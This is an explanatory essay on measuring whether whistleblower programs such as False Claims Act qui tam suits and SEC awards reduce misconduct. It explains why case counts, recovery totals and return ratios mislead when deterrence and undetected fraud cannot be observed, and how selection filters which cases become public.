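# Measuring whether whistleblower programs work when undetected misconduct cannot be observed

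## What whistleblower programs do and why their effect is hard to see

A whistleblower program is a law or scheme that protects, pays or gives a reporting channel to insiders who report misconduct. The insider might be a hospital employee who sees false bills go out, or an accountant who knows that the published profits are wrong. Such people often know about wrongdoing long before an auditor or a regulator could find it, and the programs aim to reduce misconduct by getting them to report what they know. Most misconduct stays hidden, though, so nobody can compare how much there was before and after a program started. Agencies count cases instead, but the number of cases is a poor guide to the amount of misconduct.

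### The main kinds of program

A qui tam suit is a lawsuit that a private person files on the US government's behalf under the False Claims Act, for a share of the recovery. Congress passed the Act in 1863 against Civil War profiteers and strengthened it in 1986. As Leder-Luis (2023) describes in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, the whistleblower hires an attorney and sues in federal civil court, and the government then chooses whether to "intervene" by assigning its own lawyers to the case. If it declines, the whistleblower can continue alone. The government can recover up to three times the amount of the proven false claims. The whistleblower's share is 15–25% if the government intervened and 25–30% if it did not. A little over half of these suits concern federal health programs. Whistleblowers filed 1,297 qui tam suits in fiscal 2025, a record according to the Justice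 Department.

In agency award programs, by contrast, the insider hands over what they know, and the agency alone decides whether to pursue it. *A Fresh Look at Whistleblower Rewards* (Nyreröd and Spagnolo, 2021) calls this "cash for information." The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, runs the best-known example. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, it must pay 10–30% of the money it collects when original information leads to a successful action with sanctions over $1 million. The SEC received about 27,000 reports in fiscal 2025 and made awards to 48 people, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Two individuals sent roughly 12,000 of those reports. In fiscal 2026 the number of awards rose to 65, according to *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026).

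Other laws, such as the European Union's whistleblower directive, protect whistleblowers from retaliation like dismissal but do not pay them. Who is protected depends on the law's wording. Since a 2018 Supreme Court ruling, Dodd-Frank has protected only people who report to the SEC, while a newer US law on money laundering also protects those who report to their employer. Bigus and Momsen (2023) survey the economic theory in *Whistleblowing* and find that rewards give the stronger incentive to expose misconduct, though they may have unwanted side effects, while protection reduces the personal harm that whistleblowers suffer.

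Finally, many employers run internal hotlines, which overlap with the public programs. The SEC does not require anyone to report internally first, but it may raise the award of someone who did. The Chicago Booth article *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?* describes a case that went through both channels. A former surgeon in Brazil sent the medical-device maker Zimmer Biomet an anonymous report about kickbacks, then sent another to the SEC. The company paid a $30 million penalty in 2017, and the surgeon received $4.5 million. If the company had quietly fixed the problem after the first report, there might have been no public case.

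### Catching misconduct sooner, and discouraging it

A program can reduce harm by catching misconduct earlier or more often than would happen without it. Timing matters because the harm from a fraud usually grows until somebody stops it. Nyreröd and Spagnolo give the example of Wirecard, a German payments company that faced accusations of suspect accounting in 2008, 2015 and 2016. The German regulator investigated the accusers for market manipulation. In June 2020 Wirecard admitted it could not find $2 billion, and its shares fell from €104 to below €2 in nine days. By contrast, the SEC describes an award of about $2 million to someone whose information alerted its staff to an ongoing fraud and helped limit investors' losses. The agency also cut eight awards in fiscal 2025 because the whistleblowers had waited unreasonably long to report.

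The other route is deterrence. Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, propose that it works in two ways. Managers who are tempted to misstate their accounts hold back because a colleague might report them. Managers who have done nothing wrong cannot know about every fraud in their own firm, so they tighten internal controls to find problems before a whistleblower does. Leder-Luis and Malani (2025), in *The Economics of Healthcare Fraud*, attribute health care fraud partly to expected penalties that are too low. The expected penalty is roughly the penalty times the chance of having to pay it, so a program that raises that chance has much the same effect as a bigger fine.

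Leder-Luis further divides deterrence into specific and general. Specific deterrence is the fall in the kind of misconduct a case was about, including among firms that nobody sued. General deterrence is the fall in other kinds of misconduct, as people who commit or consider unrelated frauds reassess the risk.

Earlier detection produces a case file, a date and a sum of money, but a fraud that a manager considered and dropped leaves no record. Officials at the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division wrote in 2002 that deterrence was perhaps the most important outcome of their work and also the hardest to measure.

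### Why a count of cases says so little

The problem fits in one line of algebra, which comes from research on price-fixing cartels. Davies, Mariuzzo and Ormosi (2018), in *Quantifying the deterrent effect of anticartel enforcement*, use it as the starting point for a simulation of how much cartel harm the law prevents. Adapted to whistleblower programs, it reads:

detected cases = N(1 − ω)σ

Here N is the number of cases of misconduct that would occur without the program. The deterrence rate, ω (omega), is the share of those cases that the program prevents, so people commit the remaining N(1 − ω). The detection likelihood, σ (sigma), is the probability that a committed case is detected.

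Suppose an agency detects 100 cases, and suppose that 1,000 would have occurred without the program. The agency has then caught 10% of all potential cases, which sounds like failure. But very different agencies could produce that figure:

| Enforcer | σ | ω | Deterred | Committed | Caught | Committed, never caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |
| Middling | 0.2 | 0.5 | 500 | 500 | 100 | 400 |
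| Very strong | 1 | 0.9 | 900 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The weak enforcer deters nobody and misses nine cases in ten. The very strong one prevents nine in ten and catches all the rest. Both catch 100 cases, so an outsider who sees only those cases cannot tell the two enforcers apart.

Changes in the number of cases caught over time are no easier to interpret. Suppose the middling enforcer improves, so that σ rises from 0.2 to 0.3, and would-be offenders notice, so that ω rises from 0.5 to two-thirds. The number of cases people commit falls from 500 to 333 and the number that escape falls from 400 to 233, but the number caught is still 100. If ω had risen to 0.75 instead, the agency would have caught 75 cases, a 25% decline, even though both detection and deterrence had improved. Davies and colleagues expect the detection and deterrence rates to move together in about this way, because a good record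 of detection is probably the strongest deterrent an agency has.

The SEC (2026) filed 348 enforcement actions in fiscal 2026, with or without a whistleblower. That was 22% fewer than the year before, according to Law360's *SEC Reports Continued Decline In Enforcement Actions*. The decline could mean that fraud became rarer, that the agency caught less of it, or that it chose to bring fewer cases from the same pool. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said that actions and financial remedies are "not the only or most telling measures" of enforcement, which is true but would also be true if the agency had stopped trying to enforce the law.

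Outsiders see misconduct only if someone commits it and gets caught, a condition economists call partial observability. A firm with no case against it may never have been tempted, may have been tempted and held back, or may be committing fraud today, and outsiders can't tell which. Researchers face the same problem as regulators. The Centre for Competition Policy (2017), a British research group, complained that so many of the accepted facts about cartels come from "undeterred but detected" cases.

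So people can observe only the number on the left of the equation, not the three on the right. Even that number is rough. Leder-Luis points out that some sound qui tam suits are dismissed, for instance because they cost too much to pursue, and some baseless ones are settled because the defendant dislikes risk.

N needs care because it describes a counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the thing under study. Davies and colleagues define their N as the cartels that would form with no competition policy, and they concede in a footnote that this is too simple, since private lawsuits or cheaper imports would stop some of them anyway. For a whistleblower program, the natural counterfactual is narrower. It removes only the program and leaves auditors, journalists, inspectors and ordinary police work in place. Some of the program's cases would still have come to light, perhaps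 later. Counterfactual detection is what would have been caught without the program, and when, and the program deserves credit only for the difference between that and actual detection.

### What an ideal evaluation would estimate

An evaluator with perfect information would compare the total harm from misconduct with and without the program. The program is worth having if it reduces harm by more than it costs.

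A made-up example shows how deterrence, more detection and earlier detection combine to reduce harm. Without a program, there are 1,000 frauds, and other enforcers catch 10% of them. Each fraud does $10 million of harm if nobody catches it and $5 million if somebody does. Total harm is 100 × $5 million plus 900 × $10 million, or $9.5 billion. A program then deters 10% of the frauds, doubles the likelihood of detection to 20%, and catches frauds early enough to limit the harm to $3 million each. Of the 900 remaining frauds, the 180 that are caught do $540 million of harm and the other 720 do $7.2 billion, for a total of $7.74 billion. The program has prevented $1.76 billion of harm. With the same improvements in detection but no deterrence, it would have prevented $900 million, so about half of the benefit comes from deterrence.

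In this example, even an outsider with flawless records of every case would see only 180 frauds and $540 million. They would not see the 720 live frauds, the 100 abandoned ones or anything in the alternative world. Real frauds are harder to measure because they differ in size, and large ones may be easier or harder to catch or deter than small ones. If they are, multiplying up from the known cases gives the wrong total.

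Costs are more visible but still easy to leave out. They include investigators' time, both sides' legal fees and the reports that lead nowhere. Whistleblower programs can also harm third parties, as when a doctor who fears a lawsuit withholds a treatment that the patient needs. Berger and Lee state that their study does not assess the costs of whistleblower provisions.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

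People who ask whether whistleblowing "works" may be asking whether a particular case or a change in the rules did good, or whether having a program is better than having none. Each question needs a different comparison.

For a single case, the comparison is between what happened after the report and what would have happened if that whistleblower had kept quiet, with the law otherwise the same. Leder-Luis writes down when one qui tam suit over health care is worth its costs to society:

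β[π(1 − s)R + πDₛ + D₉] + H_b > C_w + C_d + C_p + H_c

On the left, π is the probability that the suit succeeds, R the recovery and s the whistleblower's share of it. Dₛ and D₉ are the savings from specific and general deterrence, and H_b is any benefit to patients' health. The factor β is the value society puts on a dollar of public money saved. On the right are the costs to the whistleblower's side, the defendant and the public, and any harm to patients. The whistleblower and their attorney have reason to sue if their expected share exceeds their own costs (πsR > C_w), regardless of deterrence. A small fraud that would otherwise continue for decades may therefore never attract a suit, although stopping it would save a great deal. A suit over a large fraud that has already ended can bring a big settlement but no specific deterrence. Leder-Luis measures specific deterrence from Medicare claims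 but assumes that general deterrence is positive without measuring it.

Evaluating a rule change requires comparing results under the old and new rules. In December 2020, for example, the SEC began to presume the maximum 30% award in most cases where that would come to no more than $5 million, and a study could test whether this brought in better reports. *Corporate Whistleblowers and Financial Incentives* (Tutton and Brand, 2024) discusses a planned Australian review of whether past changes to the law there met their aims. It is hard to find companies that a change did not affect. Dodd-Frank reached nearly all US public companies at almost the same time, together with many other reforms. Berger and Lee addressed this problem by using earlier state laws. Some companies were already exposed to state whistleblower rewards because a state pension fund owned their shares, while others first faced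 whistleblower rewards in 2011. Comparing the two groups measures the effect of adding the federal program for companies with no such exposure before, not the combined effect of all whistleblower laws.

Whether having a program beats having none is the hardest question to answer, because it requires knowing what would happen without one. Davies and colleagues approximate this for cartels with data from times and places where cartels were legal. There is no obvious equivalent for qui tam suits, and Leder-Luis says that the Medicare study does not compare the existing enforcement system with having none. The question matters now because the constitutionality of qui tam suits is being contested in US courts. A district court in Florida held the qui tam provisions unconstitutional, but a federal appeals court vacated that ruling on September 1, 2026 (Littler, *Don’t Close the Compliance Manual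 Yet*, 2026). The appeals court left other constitutional objections undecided, and lawyers writing in Law360's *11th Circ. FCA Qui Tam Revival Queues Up Next Challenges* expect a petition to the Supreme Court.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A few large suits may each have done good while the system as a whole loses money on the many that fail. Only 35.7% of the completed health care suits in Leder-Luis's data recovered anything, and the unsuccessful ones also cost money. Raising awards from 20% to 30% might add nothing to a program that is well worth having. A program with very strong general deterrence would produce few cases, perhaps small ones, so a study of individual cases would miss most of the good it did.

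## Why recovery totals mislead

US agencies report the results of their whistleblower programs largely in dollars. In January 2026 the Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* announced the highest annual total in the Act's history. Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche said the record proved that the Act was still "one of the government's most powerful weapons against fraud." The total shows that the government won a great deal of money in court and in settlements, but it is much weaker evidence of how much fraud exists or how much the Act prevents.

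### The latest official totals

The Department of Justice's *Fraud Statistics* divide the money according to who started each case and who pursued it. These are the figures for fiscal 2025, which ended on September 30, 2025:

| Type of case | Settlements and judgments | Whistleblowers' awards |
|---|---|---|
| Qui tam, pursued by the government | $3.05 billion | $286 million |
| Qui tam, government declined | $2.29 billion | $44 million |
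| Started by the government | $1.55 billion | none |
| Total | $6.89 billion | $330 million |

Qui tam suits brought in 78% of that year's total and 71% of the $85.7 billion recovered since 1986. The share varies a lot from year to year, so the total can change for reasons unrelated to whistleblowers. In fiscal 2021 the total jumped to $5.7 billion, but $4.0 billion of that came from cases the government had started itself. The next year the total fell by 60%, even though qui tam recoveries rose from $1.7 billion to $2.0 billion.

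The SEC publishes less about its program. Its report to Congress for 2025 gives no total for the sanctions in cases that whistleblowers helped with. The agency awarded just over $60 million in fiscal 2025 and, as Smoak reports, more than $158 million in fiscal 2026. Awards must come to 10–30% of the money collected, so $60 million in awards implies collections of roughly $200–600 million, and $158 million implies roughly $530 million to $1.6 billion.

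The number of reports can also mislead, because a few people can file a large share of them. The SEC received about 27,000 reports in fiscal 2025, 8% more than the 24,980 that the law firm Phillips & Cohen gives for fiscal 2024. But the same two people sent about 12,000 of the 2025 reports and over 14,000 of the 2024 reports. Without theirs, the number rose by more than a third, from about 11,000 to about 15,000.

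### What goes into the totals

Some of the False Claims Act money has not reached the government and may never do so. *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance*, from TAF Coalition, an advocacy group that supports whistleblower rewards, acknowledges that the total includes large judgments under appeal, on which the government has so far collected nothing. One is a $1.6 billion verdict against Janssen, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson. Sidley's *FY 2025 FCA Settlements and Judgments Statistics Show Highest Recoveries Ever* (2026) lists another verdict of about $950 million. Those two cases make up 37% of the year's total. Without them, the total would have been about $4.3 billion, still well above the $3.1 billion of 2024 but not a record.

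The awards in the table give a rough check on how much money was collected, because whistleblowers are legally entitled to 25–30% of the money collected in cases the government declined. In fiscal 2024, awards in these cases came to 28% of settlements and judgments, but in fiscal 2025 they came to less than 2%. At the legal rates, the $44 million awarded in fiscal 2025 corresponds to only about $150–180 million collected, out of the $2.29 billion in the table. Delays between payments and awards could explain part of the gap, but the unpaid verdicts probably explain most of it.

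The SEC's agency-wide figures, which cover cases with and without whistleblowers, have the same problem on a larger scale. The SEC obtained court and commission orders for $17.9 billion in fiscal 2025 but, according to its later results, only $1.095 billion in fiscal 2026, a fall of 94%. Over the same two years, the money it returned to harmed investors nearly tripled, from about $262 million (Orrick, 2026) to about $731 million. An evaluator would reach opposite conclusions about the agency's performance depending on which measure they used, and would learn little from either about how much fraud there was each year, partly because money can take years to get from an order to an investor.

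Much of the money also concerns old conduct. Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Announces Highest Ever Annual False Claims Act Recoveries* (2026) notes that the 2025 recoveries came from cases filed over many years. So the year's 1,297 new qui tam suits and its $5.34 billion in qui tam recoveries mostly belong to different cases, and dividing one by the other is meaningless. They also involve different kinds of fraud, since health matters accounted for 83% of the money in fiscal 2025 but 35% of the new qui tam suits. Suits outside both health and defense more than doubled in two years, from 324 to 798. If those suits succeed, most of the money will appear in later years' totals, under officials who had nothing to do with the filings.

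Recovery totals also don't directly measure losses from fraud. With triple damages and penalties, a hospital that overbilled Medicare by $10 million could owe more than $30 million. A hospital that settles might pay much less, and usually settles without a court finding that it broke the law. The federal totals also leave out money that the same cases recover for state Medicaid programs. The total could therefore be higher or lower than the losses from these frauds, and finding out which would take a case-by-case review.

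Penalties can be large even when nobody lost money. The SEC's current leadership has criticized its predecessors over 95 actions and $2.3 billion in penalties since fiscal 2022 against firms that failed to keep records of staff messages. It says those cases identified no direct harm to investors and encouraged "inflated numbers." The current leadership has brought fewer cases, so it has an obvious reason to play down the old totals, and missing records can hide fraud. But it is right that a large penalty does not necessarily mean anyone prevented a large loss.

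### What stays out of the totals

If a whistleblower stops a fraud early, the losses that would have followed never appear in a settlement. Recovery totals can therefore make a program look more successful when people report later. Suppose a clinic overbills Medicare by $1 million a year. If a nurse reports it after one year, the government can recover at most $3 million in damages. If the nurse waits five years, the maximum is $15 million, even though the earlier report would have saved taxpayers $4 million in false bills.

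Recovery totals also leave out the frauds that people never commit because they fear being reported. Economists have tried to estimate the savings from this deterrence using Medicare billing data, and those savings can be much larger than the settlements.

Recovery totals also leave out the money and time spent on claims and investigations, including by defendants who did nothing wrong. In fiscal 2025, the SEC denied award claims from 275 people and permanently barred five others from the program for frivolous claims, which it says drain resources and delay the review of good ones. Its enforcement results for that year also exclude 1,095 investigations that it closed without bringing a case. Those investigations add nothing to the recovery total, though some may have led firms to correct misconduct and others may have wasted innocent people's time.

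### Why a recovered dollar is partly a transfer

Economists distinguish a transfer, which moves money from one person to another, from a social gain, which leaves people better off in total. Suppose a hospital bills Medicare $10 million for scans it never performed, and a qui tam suit recovers the money. Taxpayers are $10 million better off than before the suit, and the hospital's owners are $10 million worse off. The gain and loss cancel out, and both sides have paid lawyers. Most people would still want the money returned because the hospital had no right to it, but that is an argument about justice, which the $10 million doesn't measure.

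Even a pure transfer of this kind brings some social gain. Governments raise most of their money through taxes, which discourage work and investment, so raising a dollar costs the economy more than a dollar. If the extra cost were 30 cents per dollar, recovering $10 million would save the economy $3 million. The factor β in Leder-Luis's formula allows for this kind of adjustment.

The gain is larger where the fraud itself wastes resources. If the hospital actually performed the scans, on patients who didn't need them, it wasted radiologist and machine time and may have exposed patients to needless radiation. The benefit of stopping these scans depends on how many more the hospital would have done, while the settlement depends on how many it has already done.

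Awards are also transfers, because a whistleblower who receives $2 million gains what the Treasury or another fund gives up. The SEC pays its awards from a fund that it fills with money from people who broke securities law. Awards can be worth paying, since an award may make up for a lost career and the prospect of one may persuade the next insider to come forward. But when the SEC's awards rose from $60 million to $158 million, the extra $98 million was neither a benefit nor a cost to society as a whole. A few cases can also account for much of the total. In fiscal 2024, the SEC awarded over $255 million to 47 people, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024), and Phillips & Cohen report that two of them shared about $98 million. The next year, the number of recipients was almost the same, but the money fell by three-quarters.

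### The claim of a 16-to-1 return

Advocates often present recoveries as a return on public spending. TAF Coalition's *False Claims Act Enforcement* puts the return at about $20 for every $1. It relies on a 2013 study of Medicare and Medicaid cases that Jack Mayer prepared for the Taxpayers Against Fraud Education Fund. Mayer found that the federal government spent $574.6 million prosecuting health care fraud from fiscal 2008 to 2012 and recovered $9.38 billion, a ratio of 16.33 to 1. Adding criminal fines and penalties paid to the states raises the ratio to about 20 to 1.

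The ratio depends heavily on what one counts as a cost. TAF Coalition writes that the $574.6 million in costs includes the whistleblowers' share of the recoveries. That can't be right, because the Justice Department's table for health matters lists about $1.48 billion in whistleblower awards over the same five years. If the $9.38 billion is the amount before awards, subtracting them lowers the ratio to 13.8 to 1, while adding them to the costs lowers it to 4.6 to 1. If Mayer had already subtracted them, the ratio remains 16.33 to 1 and only TAF Coalition's description is wrong.

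The government's own ratio is about half of Mayer's. It covers the Health Care Fraud and Abuse Control program, through which the Justice Department and the Department of Health and Human Services fund most of their joint work against health care fraud. The program reported a return of $7.90 per dollar for fiscal 2010–2012, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Health Care Fraud and Abuse Control Program* (2013). The following year's figure was $8.10, according to Enzler's *Another Record-Breaking Year in the Government’s Campaign Against Health Care Fraud*. The two agencies spent $583.6 million on the program in fiscal 2012 alone, slightly more than Mayer counted for all five years. Some of the program's work has little to do with whistleblowers, so leaving out part of the cost is reasonable. But investigators, data and offices serve many kinds of cases, and an analyst who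 assigns less of the shared cost to whistleblower cases will get a higher return.

Even with perfect accounts, the ratio of recoveries to spending would measure only the government's cash flow. It counts every dollar recovered as the program's doing, including dollars from cases that would have surfaced anyway. It is also an average, but a legislator deciding whether to expand the program needs to know the return on the next million dollars. Prosecutors probably take the strongest and largest cases first, so a program that returns 16 to 1 on its whole budget could return 2 to 1, or lose money, on the next million.

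TAF Coalition argues that the true ratio is "definitely even greater than 20:1" because the calculation leaves out deterrence. Deterrence could be the largest benefit, but the calculation also leaves out defendants' costs and counts transfers as gains, both of which inflate the ratio. Without estimates of all three effects, nobody can say whether a full accounting would put the ratio above or below 20:1.

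### What the government's auditors concluded

The GAO examined the effectiveness of the health care fraud program and found that the agencies' indicators gave no information about whether it was reducing fraud. The agencies tracked indicators such as defendants charged, convictions and dollars recovered, which the GAO classed as outputs, meaning what the program produces.

The GAO named two main obstacles to measuring the program's effect on fraud. First, no one had a reliable estimate of how much health care fraud there was to begin with, so no one could tell whether the amount had changed. Second, even if fraud had fallen, it would have been hard to separate the program's effect from that of other measures, such as stricter checks on who may enroll to bill Medicare. The official return per dollar spent had risen from $4.90 in fiscal 2006–2008 to $7.90 in 2010–2012. Better investigators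 could have caused that rise, but so could more fraud or a few big settlements with drug companies.

Other official reviewers had similar trouble. *Health Care Fraud and Abuse Control*, an assessment on a former White House website that graded federal programs, rated the part of the program run by the health department's inspector general "Results Not Demonstrated." In a GAO review of federal employees' health plans, contracting staff said they had not adopted a measure of effectiveness for antifraud programs because they had not found a suitable one. These findings don't mean that the programs failed. The health department responded to the lack of a baseline by starting a project to estimate probable fraud in home health care, a kind of evidence that more recovery data can't replace.

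### The case for counting recoveries anyway

Defenders of recovery totals can reasonably argue that the alternatives are harder to verify. TAF Coalition's *Welcome to Fraud by the Numbers* calls its figures "cold, hard numbers," and they are, compared with estimates of deterrence. Anyone can check a settlement against the signed agreement, or a judgment against the court record. An estimate of deterrence depends on a model of what people would otherwise have done, and an agency that wanted to look good could choose assumptions that favor it.

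The totals also help Congress hold agencies accountable for using the money and powers it gives them. If a program collected almost nothing for ten years, someone should ask why, even though perfect deterrence could be the reason. Recoveries return money to Medicare and other programs, and a program that covers its own costs is easier to defend in a budget debate. Past recoveries also help whistleblowers and their lawyers judge whether a case is worth the risk.

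This is a strong argument for publishing the totals, and in more detail. Separate figures for money ordered and money collected would help, as would grouping recoveries by the year the suit began and listing the largest cases separately. It is a weaker argument for treating a rise in the total as success. Mendoza, in *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025*, sensibly tries to put the money in proportion by dividing the $5.34 billion from qui tam suits by federal spending of $7.011 trillion. Mendoza takes the result, 0.076%, as a sign that much more fraud remains to be found. That may well be true, since many estimates of fraud are far higher, but the percentage doesn't show it, because a government with very little fraud would also recover a tiny share of its spending.

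### How recoveries can fall while a program improves

A simple example shows how far the total can mislead. Suppose there are 1,000 potential frauds of $1 million each, and that the government gets back exactly what it lost in every fraud it catches. At first the program deters nobody and catches one fraud in five. Then it improves, so that it deters 80% of the frauds and catches half of the rest:

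| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence rate (ω) | 0 | 0.8 |
| Detection likelihood (σ) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Frauds committed | 1,000 | 200 |
| Caught and recovered | $200 million | $100 million |
| Missed | $800 million | $100 million |

Recoveries have halved, from $200 million to $100 million, while the money lost for good has fallen by $700 million. If the program costs $20 million a year throughout, its return has dropped from $10 to $5 per dollar spent. Triple damages would raise the recoveries to $600 million and $300 million, still a fall by half. A budget office that judged the program by its recoveries would cut it just as it began to work well.

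If the program had deterred less fraud, recoveries would have gone up. With σ at 0.5 and ω at 0.2, for instance, people would have committed 800 frauds and the government would have recovered $400 million, twice as much as at the start. The missed frauds would also have cost $400 million, four times as much as in the program with the lower recoveries.

Suppose that deterrence always equals the detection likelihood, σ, so that a program that catches 30% of frauds also deters 30%. The real relationship is unknown, but this one is easy to work with. Recoveries in millions of dollars are then 1,000 × (1 − σ) × σ. They start at zero when the program catches nothing, peak at $250 million when it catches half, and fall back toward zero as σ approaches 1, because almost no fraud is left to catch. A program with σ at 0.2 and one with σ at 0.8 both recover $160 million, but the first misses $640 million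 of fraud and the second misses $40 million.

So a rise in recoveries is a good sign before the peak, but past it, recoveries should fall as the program improves. Determining which side of the peak a program is on would require knowing how much fraud it deters and how much it misses.

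## How cases are filtered before the public sees them

A whistleblower case has to get through several stages before an outsider can count it. An employee must notice the misconduct, decide to report it, and find a lawyer or an official channel. An agency or court must then take up the case, the case must succeed, and somebody must publicize it. Most cases drop out along the way, and those that remain differ from the rest. Researchers call this process selection.

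### Multiplying the stages

Suppose people commit M frauds in a year, where M is the N(1 − ω) of the earlier equation. The number that become public through a whistleblower program is then:

public cases = M × n × r × t × s × p

Here n is the share of frauds that an employee notices, and r is the share of those that someone reports to an agency or court, with a lawyer if they need one. The agency takes up a share t of the reports, a share s of those cases succeed, and a share p of the successes become public. With made-up figures, 100 frauds might shrink like this:

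| Stage | Share that gets through | Cases left |
|---|---|---|
| People commit frauds | | 100 |
| An employee notices (n) | 60% | 60 |
| Someone reports it (r) | 30% | 18 |
| The agency takes it up (t) | 25% | 4.5 |
| The case succeeds (s) | 50% | 2.25 |
| The case becomes public (p) | 60% | 1.35 |

About 1.4 frauds in 100 become public. If the agency hired more investigators and took up half of all reports instead of a quarter, the public count would double to 2.7, even if neither fraud nor reporting changed. If the number of frauds halved at the same time, the public count would stay the same.

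To estimate the number of frauds from public cases, an analyst needs all five shares, and small errors in them multiply. If each share is 20% higher than the analyst assumes, the estimate will be about 2.5 times the true number.

The filters also change the mix of cases. Suppose half of all frauds are large and half are small, and the agency takes up 50% of reports about large frauds but only 10% of reports about small ones. If large and small frauds pass the other filters at equal rates, five out of six public cases will involve large frauds.

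### Reports that stay inside the firm

Problems that a firm fixes after an internal report usually leave no public record, so most figures on internal reporting come from people who later went outside the firm. *Going Dark(er)* (Platt, 2023) collects SEC figures showing that, in fiscal 2014 to 2021, about 75–85% of the insiders who won awards had first raised the problem internally or, under the looser definition the SEC used in some years, knew that their superiors were aware of it. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos, 2019) found a rate of 50% in a sample of more than 5,000 False Claims Act suits. The SEC figure covers only award winners, while the False Claims Act figure includes people whose suits failed, so the gap doesn't show that securities whistleblowers are more loyal to their employers. Neither figure includes employees who reported internally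 and stopped there.

Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos also found that whistleblowers were less likely to report internally at firms with weaker governance. Those firms were less likely to investigate internally and more likely to retaliate. Well-run firms probably resolve more problems privately, so the public record makes employers in general look worse than they are.

### Which whistleblowers find a lawyer

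Leder-Luis notes that whistleblowers cannot represent themselves in qui tam suits, so a small case can drop out at this stage because the whistleblower can't find a lawyer, even if the evidence is good.

The SEC accepts reports from people without lawyers, but it received an average of 49 reports to sort every working day in 2021, according to *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex*, an article by Platt, a law professor at the University of Kansas. Platt used public-records requests to study every successful whistleblower at the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives markets, from the start of their programs through 2020. Platt summarizes the findings in a 2022 CLS Blue Sky Blog post of the same title. People with lawyers won twice as many SEC awards as people without, and five times as much money. One law firm accounted for a fifth of the money, and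 clients of former SEC lawyers received about a quarter. Platt concludes that the agencies have in effect outsourced the sorting of reports to a small group of well-connected lawyers, whose fees of 30–40% may also discourage some people from reporting.

Schweller and Schepis (2022), writing for a news outlet that campaigns for whistleblowers, drew the opposite conclusion from the same records in *FOIA Documents Discredit Articles Attacking SEC Whistleblower Program*. They point out that 64 law firms had successful clients, only 12 of those firms employed former SEC staff, and 54 people won awards without a lawyer. Both sets of figures can be right, since a few firms can win much of the money even when many others also win awards.

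A bigger problem is that the data cover only successful whistleblowers. The Regulatory Review's *Uncovering Private Lawyers’ Role in Whistleblower Programs* (2024) reports Platt's view that people with lawyers are more likely to receive money. Checking this would require knowing how many unsuccessful reports came from people with lawyers, which the SEC does not publish. If two-thirds of all reports came from people with lawyers, those people would be no more likely to win than anyone else. If only a fifth did, they would be eight times as likely to win. Even then, lawyers might just be good at choosing clients who would have won anyway.

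### Which suits the Justice Department joins

Engstrom (2013), in *Public Regulation of Private Enforcement*, studied about 4,000 qui tam suits filed between 1986 and 2011 and found that the Justice Department intervened in, or joined, about a quarter of them. Of the suits it joined, 90% recovered money, and together they brought in about $24 billion, or 94% of all the money recovered. Most of the other suits recovered nothing.

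The department may be good at picking strong cases, or its help may make cases strong. Engstrom calls the first merits-screening and the second merits-making. Government lawyers can help by working directly with officials at the agency that lost the money and by threatening to exclude a contractor from future government business. The two explanations are hard to separate because nobody can directly observe how strong a case was before the department joined it.

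If merits-making explains even part of the gap, some suits fail because the department turned them down. Engstrom's team hand-coded a sample of 460 suits and found that about 60% of those the department declined showed no further litigation before the whistleblower dropped them. Some judges have nonetheless treated a refusal to join as a sign that a suit is weak. The department may also refuse because it can't tell whether a suit is strong. POGO's *Justice Department Plan to Weed Out Frivolous Whistleblower Cases* describes suits over contract fraud in Iraq that the department reviewed for more than four years before admitting that it was "not able to make a fully informed decision regarding intervention."

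The department's decisions also varied with factors other than merit. Holding other factors constant, Engstrom found that the department was about 7 percentage points less likely to join a suit against a Fortune 100 company and 8 points less likely to join one against a top defense contractor. It was 9 points more likely to join if the whistleblower's law firm had filed at least ten earlier suits, and it joined fewer suits when its lawyers were busier. These gaps could partly reflect differences in the quality of the suits. For example, large companies might attract weaker suits because they have more money to pay.

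A 1994 court ruling provides better evidence. The federal appeals court for California and other western states held that the Justice Department had no absolute right to veto a settlement unless it had joined the suit. The department then became about 14 percentage points more likely to join suits there, compared with the rest of the country. The ruling gave the department a new reason to join suits, but it is unlikely to have made fraud more common or the evidence in those suits stronger.

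Heese, Krishnan and Ramasubramanian (2020) found that the department was more likely to join cases with a higher chance of victory and a larger payout, and that it investigated them for longer. They conclude that its performance measures influence which cases it pursues. Consistent with this, Engstrom found that recoveries jumped in the July–September quarter, just before the government's fiscal year ends and the department announces its annual total. But recoveries were also high in the following quarter, so a rush to meet the deadline can't fully explain the pattern.

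Heese, Krishnan and Ramasubramanian also found that whistleblowers avoid courts and agencies where the department rarely joins suits, so the shares in the formula can move together. If t fell from 25% to 12.5% in the example above, and people responded by reporting 20% instead of 30% of the frauds they noticed, the public count would fall by two-thirds, from 1.35 to 0.45.

After the department joined a case, the firm involved tended to improve its internal controls, its employee relations and the independence of its board. The researchers found no such changes when whistleblowers sued alone, and infer that public enforcement deters more fraud. The difference may also arise because the department picks the cases it expects to win, and the firms in those cases may have had more to fix.

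The filter also changes over time. Engstrom found that the department had not asked a court to dismiss any of the 460 suits in the sample. But in January 2018 the department issued a memo telling government lawyers to consider seeking dismissal more often, and it then sought many more dismissals, according to Bloomberg Law's *Consequences of DOJ’s Granston Memo*. More recently, the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* notes that large cuts in federal staff leave agencies with fewer resources to follow up leads.

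### Seals, private settlements and redacted orders

A qui tam suit starts out secret. The whistleblower files the complaint under seal and serves it only on the government, which can then investigate before the defendant can destroy evidence. By law the seal lasts 60 days, but courts can extend it, and many suits stay sealed for years. Kramer Levin's *Digging Into FCA Stats* calculates that defendants spent a total of about 17,270 years in qui tam cases over a decade. About 6,000 of those years came after the suits were unsealed, so roughly two-thirds of the time passed in secret.

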